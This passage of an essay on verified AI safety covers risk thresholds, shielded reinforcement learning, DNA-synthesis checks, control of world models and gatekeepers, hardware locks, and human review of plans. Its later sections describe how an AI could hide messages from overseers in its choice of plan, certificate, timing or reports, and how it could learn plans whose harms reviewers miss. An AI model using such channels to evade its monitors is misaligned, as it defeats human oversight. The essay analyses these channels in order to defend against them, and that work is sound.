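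A threshold for single actions can also be misleading, because risk accumulates over many actions. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10% per pull. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is about 93%. Keeping the total risk over those 25 pulls below 1% would require a threshold of about 0.04% per pull.

Excessive caution is the first open problem the paper lists. A simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. The researchers suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, which might limit how much the AI loses. But caution can also help prevent sensor tampering. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the sensors have recorded harm" make identical predictions until somebody tampers with the sensors, so earlier data cannot show which is true. A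 guardrail with a small enough α will probably keep both theories, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the true theory.

Bengio's group has since made the guardrail part of a design called Scientist AI, a system trained to explain and predict but not to pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that Scientist AI estimate the probability that another AI's action will cause harm, and reject the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

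A later version, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), measures how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, changes the log-odds of harm. The odds are the probability that harm occurs divided by the probability that it does not. A threshold that allowed the odds to double would let a risk rise from one in a million to two in a million, or from 10% to about 18%. Unlike a limit on the simple difference in probability, it would stop a plan that made a very rare disaster a hundred times as likely.

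Small increases can still accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds by 1% and the increases compounded, a risk of one in a million would become about 2%. The 2026 paper therefore adds a second threshold for the whole deployment, but no rule for dividing it among the answers. Lowering this threshold makes more versions of the predictor count as dangerous, so it is harder to show that training is unlikely to produce one. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off but do not try to resolve it. The paper also assumes that withholding an answer is safe.

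### Blocking whatever might enter a human cell

Ammann has proposed a strict rule for one of the hardest subjects, the safety of synthetic DNA. A virus has to enter human cells to infect anybody, so a gatekeeper could block every sequence that might enable a virus to do so. Critics had argued that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire human body, molecule by molecule. Ammann replies that only a precise forecast, such as how often a patient will cough, would require this.

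The check would pair each protein the sequence codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells. It would simulate how the two interact within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius, to test whether the viral protein could help a virus enter a cell. If a sequence coded for ten proteins and human cells displayed 3,000, this would take 30,000 small simulations, which is much more feasible than simulating a human body.

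The rule would also block some gene therapies, because many of them use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. Many other useful drugs bind to proteins on the cell surface, so Ammann suggests a refinement. For each protein that might help a virus enter, researchers would look for an antibody that neutralises it, and a DNA synthesiser would refuse only the sequences for proteins with no known antibody. Hospitals would be able to make the antibodies, and a monitoring network would look for the dangerous sequences in the environment. Ammann says this is beyond current capabilities. The refinement would also weaken the original guarantee that dangerous sequences never exist, because it would allow some of them and rely on hospitals to respond in time.

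Critics doubt that biologists know enough for either version. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that a proof would require quantum chemistry and that the function of much human genetic material is unknown, citing the recent discovery that some RNA in the gut assembles itself into rectangles for no known reason. Another critic, who favours verified software, points out that nobody can yet prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in another computer, even though computers are fully known systems. Proving that a piece of DNA has no harmful indirect effect on a body would be much harder.

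These objections are strongest against a proof that a sequence is safe in every respect. Ammann's rule needs only one step that every infection must include, which is a sensible way to get a bound without a complete theory of disease. But the model still has to be right about that step. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a check that considered only proteins might miss them. A wheat virus would pass the check and could still cause a famine. A virus one or two mutations away from entering human cells would also pass unless the rule blocked every similar sequence, which would block more therapies too. An approved list of sequences would require much less biological modeling, but it would block everything new.

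### What caution has cost in experiments

Researchers have measured how much strict limits reduce performance mainly in reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. A *shield* checks each action and replaces or forbids the unsafe ones, much like a gatekeeper with a fallback controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) compared a shield with two methods that limit violations only on average. The shield had to learn how each simulated system behaves, but after training it kept every system safe. The table shows the reward earned with the shield on five of the ten tasks, next to that of the higher-scoring of the two other methods.

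| Task | Reward with the shield | Reward with the other method | How often the other method was safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart moving at a set speed | 30.7 | 171.0 | 81% |
| Pass several awkwardly placed obstacles | 15.5 | 33.4 | 0% |
| Pass one obstacle | 32.2 | 32.9 | 100% |
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3 | 73.2 | 88% |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | 1,000 | 1,005 | 98% |

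On the first task, the second of the two methods earned 152.0 and was safe 98% of the time. Raising safety from 98% to 100% therefore meant giving up about four fifths of the reward. Part of this loss came from the shield's lack of an exact physics model, since two equally safe methods that had one earned 43.2 and 65.1.

The hopping robot seems to have been paralysed in the way Collman predicted. The shield intervened at every step, so the fallback controller always operated the robot. Its score of 1,000 equals the full bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps, which suggests that it earned almost nothing for moving forward. Goodall attributes this to the fallback controller, which engineers could verify only in a small region around one posture.

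More data reduces the reward lost to strict limits. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents with shields built from few observations earned less reward than they could have and were much safer than required. As observations accumulated, the results approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities. Agents whose shields used the best estimates as if they were exact earned more at first but often missed the safety target.

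Other experiments found little or no loss. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to cross a slippery grid without falling into lava. Agents shielded at risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% both reached a high reward early, while an unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shields improved both average and worst-case results when agents had to learn from small sets of past records. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested AI agents on domain-specific tasks and found that 20% to 78% of runs broke rules that simple programs could have enforced. Enforcing those rules did not make the agents less useful.

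These results are more consistent than they seem. Falling into lava loses the agent a point, so a shield that prevents it also helps the agent to score. Safety and reward conflict when risky behaviour earns more. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports nearly full rewards in four grid worlds but a lasting trade-off in a media-streaming task. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that safety can reduce reward in such cases, and that rewards drop for a while each time the shield updates its model. In all these experiments the designers could define harm exactly. A general limit on catastrophes would have to work with a much vaguer definition and in a much larger world, so it would probably reduce reward more.

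### Who sets the threshold, and on what evidence

Mathematics can show the drawbacks of each threshold, but people have to decide which drawbacks to accept. Bengio and colleagues treat the definition of harm and the risk limit for a whole deployment as value judgements, and leave both to the designer. This seems wrong for general limits. A company that sells an AI's services earns money from the plans that pass, while strangers may bear much of the risk. A regulator is biased towards limits that are too strict, because people will blame it for an outbreak but seldom for a water system that nobody built. It would be better for a public body to set the threshold and for operators to publish what the gatekeeper blocks, so that people can see when useful plans are blocked as well as when harmful ones pass.

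It is fairly easy to estimate how many harmless plans the gatekeeper blocked and what they would have been worth, because experts can examine a random sample of rejected plans. Harmful plans that passed are harder to find before they do damage. Testers can submit plans known to be dangerous. If the gatekeeper blocks all 300 plans in such a test, the testers can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 1% of similar ones. But a capable AI may find plans unlike any that the testers thought of.

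Operating experience cannot confirm a very low threshold. To be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a million per plan, an operator would need to run about three million plans without an accident, which would take nearly 1,400 years at one plan every four hours. The evidence must therefore come mostly from the world model, and the model's reliability limits how low a threshold is worth setting. If the model is dangerously wrong about one plan in 1,000, lowering the threshold from one in a million to one in a billion makes almost no difference to the total risk, although it may block many more useful plans. Designers would do better to improve the model first.

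A deployment could therefore start with a strict threshold, which the public body would relax as the model proved reliable. The principal should not be able to relax it, because anyone who can raise the threshold far enough can get any plan past the general limits.

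## When the person setting the task is malicious or careless

A successful check proves only that a plan meets its specification, so a harmful specification yields a verified harmful plan. Suppose a contractor who runs a town's water supply writes a task specification that requires poisoned water to reach every household by noon with probability at least 99.9%. The verifier checks plans against this specification as it would any other. A plan that passes is more dangerous than one the contractor might have devised alone, because the proof rules out many mishaps that could have spoiled the attack.

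The general limits can stop this plan if the contractor cannot edit them, because every plan must meet them, whatever its task. This protection depends largely on who writes the limits, who maintains the world model and who runs the gatekeeper.

### Malice, negligence and harm to outsiders

A contractor who openly asks for poison is easy to stop, but a cleverer one could lie about local facts. The person setting the task will often be the one who enters into the world model where each pipe leads. If the contractor labels the town's main pipe as leading to a disused quarry, the model predicts no deaths and the plan passes.

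The contractor could also split the job. One plan is to buy pesticide for a farm, another to fit a valve and a third to schedule maintenance at the waterworks. Each is harmless if everyone behaves as usual, so a limit applied to one plan at a time may allow all three. A cautious world model would include the possibility that somebody combines them, but if it included everything a person could do with a valve, the limit would block most valve sales.

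Negligence is easier to guard against than malice, because a negligent principal is not looking for gaps. A plant manager in a hurry might copy a specification from another plant, where the solvent is less volatile. Careful engineers make mistakes too, but this manager also skips the tests that would reveal them. An outside inspector could make the tests compulsory, so that the gatekeeper accepts a new task specification only after the specification has blocked a set of schedules known to be dangerous at that plant. This would catch the copied specification but not the contractor's, which may look sensible.

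Some people who set tasks for an AI serve their customers well but harm others. Suppose a bottling company uses a verified AI to run its wells. Its customers get clean, cheap water, but nearby farmers' wells run dry. Nobody dies, and the local law may allow it. To prevent this, a general safety limit would have to count lost income as harm, but then it would also stop a new bakery from taking customers from an old one.

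An instruction that harms customers can look just as ordinary. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) discusses a shopping platform that instructs its AI agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. Under agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, this disloyalty counts as a harm to the user. If it cost each of ten million users $2 a month, they would lose $240 million a year, but a safety limit meant for catastrophes would not apply.

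Police forces and armies pose a different problem because they sometimes use force lawfully. A limit on added deaths would stop a government from using verified AI to defend the country, so governments would probably demand an exemption. That exemption would remove the limit for the users who could do the most damage.

### The law as a limit that principals cannot edit

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings be loyal to their principals only within the law and refuse illegal orders. This limit could apply to governments too. O'Keefe and colleagues fear a government staffed by "AI henchmen" that may follow unlawful orders more readily than human officials. Lawsuits afterwards offer weak protection, because immunity doctrines often shield the state and its agents. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan,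 2025) therefore calls for verifying that an agent will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before it receives any government power.

The proposal fills a gap that AI creates in agency law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that agency law assumes an agent has its own duty to obey the law. This helps stop principals from profiting by harming others through the people who work for them. An AI agent has no such duty unless somebody creates one.

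The law covers fraud, theft and much else besides catastrophes, and no single company can rewrite it. But O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI systems to read laws in ordinary language, whereas earlier scholars imagined engineers translating a few rules into code. This is level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for specifications, where a black-box AI interprets the words, so a verifier would have no formal requirement to prove. The law also permits some serious harms, perhaps including the dry wells, and a ruler who controls the legislature can permit more.

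### Who controls the world model and the gatekeeper

Locking the general limits is not enough if the person setting the task can change the world model. Dalrymple's defence against manipulative plans relies on a model that assumes little about how people behave. He concedes that someone could still misuse the system by swapping in a detailed model of how people respond to language. The resulting plan would probably include persuasion.

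In that scenario, nobody has touched the safety limits, and every proof is still valid. The change might even look like good engineering, since a more precise model gives tighter bounds and lets more useful plans through. In the simpler tank example, the worst-case risk was 0.2% because a worker sometimes opens the hot-water inlet. If someone deletes the worker from the model, the bound drops to zero, but the tank is as dangerous as before.

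The table shows what a malicious person could do at the waterworks by controlling one part of the arrangement.

| Part under the person's control | What they could do |
|---|---|
| Task specification | Order any harm that the general limits allow |
| General limits | Permit a poisoning, or forbid plans that would help a rival |
| World model | Mark the main pipe as disused, so that no plan appears to hurt anyone |
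| Gatekeeper | Open the valves without any check |
| Records of which software is running | Show inspectors a proof about one controller and run another |

Ammann lists the last of these among the open problems for ARIA's programme. A regulator who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe it concerns the system actually in use.

Dividing the work would be safer. The public body that sets the risk threshold could also write the general limits, scientists outside the company could maintain the world model, and the principal could write only the task specification. Inspectors would still have to confirm local facts, such as where the pipes lead. This much work is reasonable for a waterworks, but it would be hard to justify for an AI that sets up a thousand small deployments a day.

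### Locks in the hardware

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building the check into machines, which they call *provably compliant hardware*. A powerful chip would run a program only if it came with a proof that it obeyed the chip's rules. Drones, factory robots and DNA synthesisers would contain secure chips that checked each action before the device carried it out. Other rules would govern changes to the chips' rules, for instance by requiring a vote.

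Tegmark and Omohundro say that this could "eliminate misuse". A user cannot talk an AI into doing something that it provably cannot do, and someone who downloads an open model cannot run it on a chip that rejects it. Both points are right, but they apply only to misuse that the rules forbid. Even perfect hardware would not protect against the contractor's mislabelled pipe, because the false statement is in the world model.

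Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The proposed defense is a check at every stage, from the design software to the drones. A drone could require a valid flight permit before taking off, but the design software would have to prove that its molecules are safe for humans, which is much harder. Critics consider this kind of proof the furthest out of reach.

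The scheme needs strong institutions. Tegmark and Omohundro would require every maker of powerful chips to fit the lock, wherever the maker operates. They compare this requirement to the approval of new drugs, except that the hardware would enforce the decision automatically. Somebody would also have to track or retire the chips that people already own. Inspectors would need access to the factories, because a saboteur can hide a flaw in a chip's circuits. In one known attack, a tiny added component charges when a program uses a rare instruction, and the component eventually opens a back door.

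The people in charge of a safeguard also have to use it properly. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000.

Some of the safeguards could be used to cause harm. A chip can protect its secret keys from thieves by erasing them when its sensors detect tampering. But an attacker who only wants to stop the town's pumps could tamper with the chip to trigger the erasure, a risk that Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge. They also describe chips that stop working without a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens from a regulator. The regulator could then halt a dangerous AI within minutes by withholding tokens, but this could also shut down every waterworks and hospital that depended on them. Courts would need to be able to review the regulator's decisions quickly, and the waterworks would need a fallback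 controller that runs without tokens.

### A list of approved DNA sequences

Omohundro would allow DNA synthesisers to make only sequences that a biosafety board has listed as safe. This is stricter than blocking a list of known pathogens, which a new pathogen could get past. With an approved list, a new pathogen could get through only if the board made a mistake. The board could also publish its list, whereas a complete list of dangerous sequences would be useful to attackers.

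The machine's part is easy to verify, but the proposal leaves a great deal of biology to the board. Researchers often want small variations on a known gene. A gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ from it in one letter and about 4.5 million that differ in two. The board could not review them all, so it would have to approve families of sequences by a general rule. To write that rule, it would need much of the biological theory that the list was meant to make unnecessary.

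The board would have to resist pressure from companies that want their own products approved or a competitor's kept off the list. It would have to work fast enough that honest laboratories did not try to bypass it, and consider what customers could assemble from approved pieces. Manufacturers and owners would need to fit the lock to every synthesiser, including old ones. Omohundro says today's machines let anybody make anything.

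### Limits on computing power

Dalrymple proposes worldwide limits on computing power, assuming that dangerous capabilities require a lot of hardware, which governments could control as they control very dangerous substances. One example in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues is a data centre whose management system provably obeys legal caps on computation and blocks unauthorised programs.

Proofs could help rival countries enforce such caps. The operator of a data centre could give a foreign inspector a certificate that the centre had kept to its cap. If the certificate used a *zero-knowledge proof*, which establishes a statement without revealing anything else, the inspector would learn nothing about the centre's customers. Dalrymple and colleagues say that several nuclear treaties succeeded largely because each side could check on the other.

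A certificate for one data centre does not cover a second one that the country has hidden, so governments would also have to accept searches, or track chips from the factory onwards. A cap works only while dangerous AI needs large computers. Omohundro has warned that even models small enough for a phone may become powerful enough to cause harm. A cap low enough to cover phones would require monitoring almost everyone.

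### Bargaining over the specification

The farmers with dry wells lost out partly because nobody consulted them. Dalrymple would let all the stakeholders submit their own world models and specifications and then look for a *Nash bargaining solution*, a compromise named after the mathematician John Nash. If uᵢ(x) is stakeholder i's score for plan x, the method chooses the plan that maximises the product

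(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × …

over the plans that leave everyone at least as well off as the baseline. Here dᵢ is the score that stakeholder i could expect if negotiations failed. Dalrymple's baseline is that a stakeholder picked at random would decide alone.

Suppose a town's residents and some farmers share a reservoir. Each side scores its own favourite plan 1 and the other side's favourite 0, so each can expect 0.5 from a random choice between the two. The third column of numbers gives the product for three compromises.

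| Plan | Residents' score | Farmers' score | Product | Product after the farmers change their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More water for the farmers | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.020 | **0.220** |
| An even split | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.063** | 0.188 |
| More water for the residents | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.020 | 0.045 |

The even split wins, and neither side had to compare its gains with the other's. Now suppose the farmers declare that their favourite plan is to cut off the town entirely, which the residents score at −1. The residents' expected score from a random choice drops to 0, and the last column shows that the farmers' preferred compromise now wins. A malicious stakeholder can therefore gain by threatening something terrible. The organisers could prevent this by excluding any favourite that breaks the general limits, but they would then need to set those limits before the bargaining begins, so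 they could not easily use this method to set them.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a society should permit at all, a question closer to that of general limits. One of its rules gives every minority a veto in proportion to its size. A group with a share s of the voters can block an option if none of its members consents to it and all of them prefer more than 1 − s of the available options to it. If 25 of 100 residents live below a dam, rank ten plans in the same order and don't consent to the last two, they can block both. A larger guaranteed veto could leave society with no permitted option. Dong and colleagues also offer a version in which the veto's strength depends on how many voters support the option. They tested various rules on five datasets, including elections and moral judgements, and found that rules that don't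 guarantee a protection in theory also violated it on real data.

The veto depends on who draws up the list of options. If the dam's owner expands the list to twenty by adding ten absurd plans that the 25 residents like even less than the two they wanted to block, the residents can block four of the absurd plans but neither of those two. A neutral body would have to write the list and decide who counts as a voter. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) does not count the company that controls an AI system as a stakeholder, and it points out that many AI systems today have no way to take democratic input.

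*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls disagreement about how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable", but says procedures like voting should help manage it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report who defines each safety constraint and whether the constraint suppresses some groups more than others. Designers of general limits could report this now, before anyone settles on a voting rule.

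ARIA has funded some of this research through the programme that Ammann now directs. In 2024 the programme offered £3.4 million for work on how people should deliberate over specifications and bargain when they disagree, and on how to find out how often a society would tolerate accidents of different sizes. The nuclear industry expresses such limits as curves, which might allow an accident that kills ten people once a century but one that kills a thousand only once in 100,000 years. The programme funded six teams, including O'Keefe's on law-following AI and one led by Markus Brill, a co-author of the work on collective consent.

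The 2024 call also sought rules for the organisations that build or deploy gatekeepers. It suggested that the funded teams might stress-test the governance of an organisation that ARIA planned to choose for its machine-learning work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency abandoned that selection shortly before applications closed, so the teams lost a natural place to test their ideas. Ammann's 2026 account of the programme still treats *stewardship* as an open problem. Ammann uses the term to mean keeping the institutions around verified AI accountable and preserving the channels through which people now influence them.

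### Attackers who avoid the check, and governments that own it

Malicious people can avoid a gatekeeper by using an AI that doesn't have one. Tegmark and Omohundro give the early examples of a language model whose weights were leaked within a week of Meta's releasing it to researchers, and of another open model that an anonymous hacker turned into "Chaos-GPT", whose stated goal was to destroy humanity. For unverified AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a developer can argue either that a model can't help with severe harm or that safeguards, such as training it to refuse, keep the risk tolerably low. The first argument weakens as models become more capable, and anyone with a copy of the weights can try to train the refusals away.

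This objection shows that gatekeepers on AI systems could not stop misuse in general, but it has much less force against checks at the points an attack must pass through. A synthesiser with an approved list would reject a dangerous order regardless of which AI designed it. ARIA's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet. A gatekeeper on the waterworks' own AI is still useful, because the contractor has access to the valves and outside attackers do not.

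Strengthening these checks gives more power to whoever controls them. Omohundro favours eventually running all AI systems on a single proven infrastructure. A government that captured this infrastructure could add a limit forbidding any plan that helps the opposition organise, and every gatekeeper would enforce it without error. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of this danger, warning that technical safety work will be useless if the first company to build superintelligence can take over its national government, and that small groups with great power become targets for bribery and blackmail. Supporters of an international agreement to restrict AI also concede that it would open some paths to authoritarian rule, although they consider the present course riskier.

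Dalrymple and colleagues reply that explicit specifications make democratic oversight easier, since outsiders can read them and challenge their assumptions, as regulators do in other safety-critical industries. This is an advantage over an AI whose rules exist only in its weights. But outsiders can read the specifications only if the controller publishes them, and even then may have no power to change them.

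Keeping the central limits few and narrow would reduce the danger, because a ruler could misuse a limit that forbids "social harm" much more easily than one that only forbids mass killing. But narrow limits leave more of the harms that resemble ordinary business to legislators and courts.

Control over the limits could also be shared. Suppose every change needs votes from three of five separate bodies, and a faction has a 10% chance of gaining influence over each body. If these chances are independent, the faction has about a 0.9% chance of gaining a majority. If one government appoints all five bodies, the chance could be as high as 10%.

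## Human approval of verified plans

Even honest institutions can leave something out of the safety limits they write, but a human reviewer might notice the omission before a plan takes effect. The reviewer could examine the specification and world model used to verify the plan, the plan itself, or a simulation of its effects. Dalrymple thinks people should mainly approve the specification and world model.

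### Why audit the specification instead of the plan

The two general limits and three task requirements for the invented electricity grid fit on one page. A four-hour plan that sends a command to each of 200 machines every minute contains 48,000 commands. Nobody could read them all in time, let alone work out their combined effect. Dalrymple expects plans for more ambitious tasks to be too complex for any team to check. He hopes people can instead check the specification and the concepts used in the world model, because scientific principles and requirements are generally much simpler than engineering blueprints. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays it well.

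This is convincing for the requirements but less convincing for the world model. A plan for a town's reservoir may be a short list of valve settings, while the model that predicts its effects must cover rainfall, pipes and disease. But people can audit a model once and use it for many plans. The grid's AI makes about 2,190 plans a year, so 2,000 hours spent auditing its model would come to less than an hour per plan in the first year.

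Eric Drexler, whose open-agency model influenced Dalrymple's plan, expects more from having people read plans. In that model, AI systems write their plans in a form that people can interpret, instead of keeping them inside a network. This works well for short plans, but people would have to read a summary of a long one, and a summary of 48,000 commands can easily omit a crucial command.

People can judge simulations more easily than formulas or commands, since anyone can see that a simulated town has lost power. But if the AI's training rewards it for simulations that people like, it may learn to produce plans whose harms people don't notice. Dalrymple would therefore use people's reactions only to find safety requirements that the designers forgot.

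For example, people watching a simulation of Plan B for the grid might object that it disconnects 40,000 homes through a freezing night. The engineers would then add a requirement that no home loses power for more than half an hour. The AI would plan to meet that requirement and get no reward for pleasing the viewers, so it would have no training incentive to fool them. But the engineers will stop adding requirements once the simulations look acceptable, so a harm that nobody can see in a simulation will still get through.

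### From the certificate to a decision

Writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple outlined a review process that ends with a collective decision. He now calls that draft largely outdated, and no later publication gives a full procedure. Combined with a gatekeeper and a fallback controller, the process might run like this at the grid:

1. Specialists review the world model and the specification. A version-control system records who has checked each part, whose judgement they relied on and where they disagree.
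2. The AI proposes a plan. The verifier bounds its risks, and a small trusted program checks the certificate.
3. Reviewers receive a report on what the plan should do and what would happen without it. The report includes the bounds, the main assumptions and some simulated outcomes.
4. The reviewers approve or refuse the plan, perhaps by a weighted majority vote.
5. If they approve, the gatekeeper releases the plan for four hours. If they refuse, the fallback controller runs the grid.

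The certificate proves that the plan meets the specification in the world model, so the reviewers need not repeat that check. They still have to judge whether the specification omits something, whether the plan's benefits justify its permitted risk, and whether the model still matches the grid. Suppose 30,000 people are at a stadium concert tonight, and nobody has entered the concert in the model. An operator who knows this has good reason to refuse a plan that might cut power to the stadium, even though the plan's certificate is valid.

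When reviewers reject a plan, the engineers should turn the reason into a new requirement before the AI plans again. If the AI could just submit another plan, it would eventually get a bad one past an imperfect reviewer. A reviewer who wrongly approves one bad plan in ten has about a 65% chance of approving at least one of ten bad plans.

### Tools for finding what a specification omits

The drafting tools that ARIA funds are part of a wider set that Ammann calls for in the programme's 2026 thesis. These tools would support six kinds of work on specifications and the assumptions around them. The table gives examples of this work for the grid.

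| Kind of work | What a tool might do at the grid |
|---|---|
| Authoring | Turn an engineer's diagram of a power line into a formal limit on its load, and back again |
| Elicitation | Ask hospital managers and grid operators about needs that they have never written down |
| Auditing | Reveal a hidden assumption, such as that two power stations never fail together |
| Scalable oversight | Show people the few decisions that need their attention, and where each one came from |
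| Iteration | Update the model, the requirements and the guarantees together when the company adds a wind farm |
| Run-time monitoring | Report readings that contradict the world model |

The auditing tools are most useful for finding omissions. Dalrymple's early draft proposes two kinds of AI service for this. One searches for histories that the world model allows but that people would find very surprising, which may reveal a mistake in the model. The other searches for histories that satisfy the specification but that people would strongly disapprove of, much as an AI might test a draft of the tank's specification. For the grid, it might find a night in which the same poor district loses power every two hours.

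In an earlier description of the programme, ARIA also mentions AI assistants that choose sample histories for people to spot-check. Random samples would rarely reveal an uncommon harm. If one simulated history in 1,000 contains it, a reviewer who watches 100 random histories has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. A directed search could do much better if the AI can predict what people would object to. The search would probably not help with Plan D, which slowly poisons a reservoir, unless the simulation ran for years and showed people's health.

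### Information hidden in the choice of a plan

Dalrymple's worry about messages hidden in engineering designs applies to plans of every kind. When several plans are acceptable, the AI can convey information by which one it chooses. A free choice among N acceptable plans can carry up to log₂ N bits. If eight heating schedules would all pass the check at the chemical plant, the AI's choice can carry up to three bits, enough to answer three yes-or-no questions.

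A large design can contain a long message. Suppose a bridge has 8,000 details, such as the exact position of a bolt, that could each be set in either of two ways without affecting its safety. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ acceptable designs, so choosing one can convey 8,000 bits, or about 1,000 characters of text. The message could be for a person or for another AI that later reads the design.

Proponents have suggested requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. Most tasks have many solutions, so designers would have to add tie-breaking rules. At the chemical plant, they could ask for the safe schedule that uses the least energy and, if several use equally little, the one that comes first in numerical order.

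This makes the proof harder. To show that one schedule is safe, the verifier needs to consider only that schedule, but to show that it is the cheapest safe one, the verifier must also rule out every cheaper schedule. When this is too difficult, proponents would settle for an upper bound on the *entropy* of the choice, which is the average amount of information it carries. If the AI picks plan i with probability pᵢ, the entropy is

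H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ ≤ log₂ N.

The two sides are equal when every plan is equally likely. If the verifier can show that at most 16 plans were acceptable, each choice carries no more than four bits. Over a year of four-hour plans, this could still add up to 8,760 bits, or about 1,100 characters. Even an AI that could only answer or decline could convey about 270 characters a year through its pattern of refusals.

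The uniqueness proof limits only the AI's choice of plan. Many different proofs can establish the same theorem, so the AI could also encode a message in the certificate, and only the checking program should read the certificate. The AI could also signal by varying how long it takes to answer, unless the gatekeeper releases every answer at a fixed time. If the same AI writes the reviewers' report, it has thousands of characters it can use to persuade them. It would be safer to have a simple program write the report by filling in a fixed template.

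### Experiments on reading formal specifications

Dalrymple's approach requires people to read a formal specification and understand what it permits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether 62 adults could do this with specifications written in *signal temporal logic*, a language for stating what must be true of a system's measurements and when. For example, a specification in this language could require a robot to stay at least two squares from a wall for the next ten steps.

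The participants looked at positions in a game of capture the flag, each with a specification that restricted how one team could move. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases, with the specification written as a formula, in English or as a decision tree.

Participants got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could have expected to score about 50%. The English versions and decision trees did not significantly help. When a specification allowed a losing plan, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that they may have looked for one winning plan instead of considering every plan the specification allowed.

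People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 most familiar with them were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers claiming that people can interpret specifications of this kind, but none of the papers had tested the claim on anyone except their own authors.

Most of these participants had no training, and all were new to the task. In *STL*, a follow-up study with 55 people, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make reviewers think harder. Two groups had to draw example routes for a robot before answering. They needed three winning routes to call a specification valid, or one losing route to call it invalid. One of these groups also learned whether its routes met the specification.

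| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and guessing would have scored 50%. The figures leave out eight people who gave up. Participants may have struggled partly because three winning routes do not prove that every route wins, and drawing them may keep attention on the routes that work. One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Safety reviewers need to think this way, and Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants.

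Programmers reading familiar code also struggled. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written postconditions. The programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Those who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97. Neither programming experience nor experience of writing such conditions predicted who would do well.

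In this experiment, a postcondition was incorrect if it rejected some correct results. For a safety reviewer, a specification that accepts bad results is more dangerous. The programmers also rated how completely each postcondition described its function, but their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of bugs it could catch.

Suppose, generously, that reviewers notice dangerous omissions as often as these programmers noticed errors. A company writes 1,000 specifications, of which 100 are faulty, and uses only those that every reviewer approves. If the reviewers make mistakes independently, the results are:

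| Number of reviewers | Good specifications approved | Faulty specifications approved | Faulty share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| One | 666 | 51 | 7% |
| Two | 493 | 26 | 5% |
| Three | 365 | 13 | 3.5% |

One reviewer barely improves the odds, and three together reject most of the good specifications. Real reviewers also tend to miss the same faults. In the experiment, only 10% of programmers noticed that a postcondition for finding the shared elements of two lists was wrong when a list contained duplicates. If three reviewers each had a 10% chance of catching such a fault, all three would miss it 73% of the time.

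### Review with help from AI

Adding accurate AI-written comments in plain English to the postconditions did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Kaufman and Murali had planned their experiment to test such explanations and expected them to help. Comments that left out part of the condition made people less accurate than exact comments did. They also made people more confident than having no comment did, with an average rating of 4.25 out of 5 instead of 3.99.

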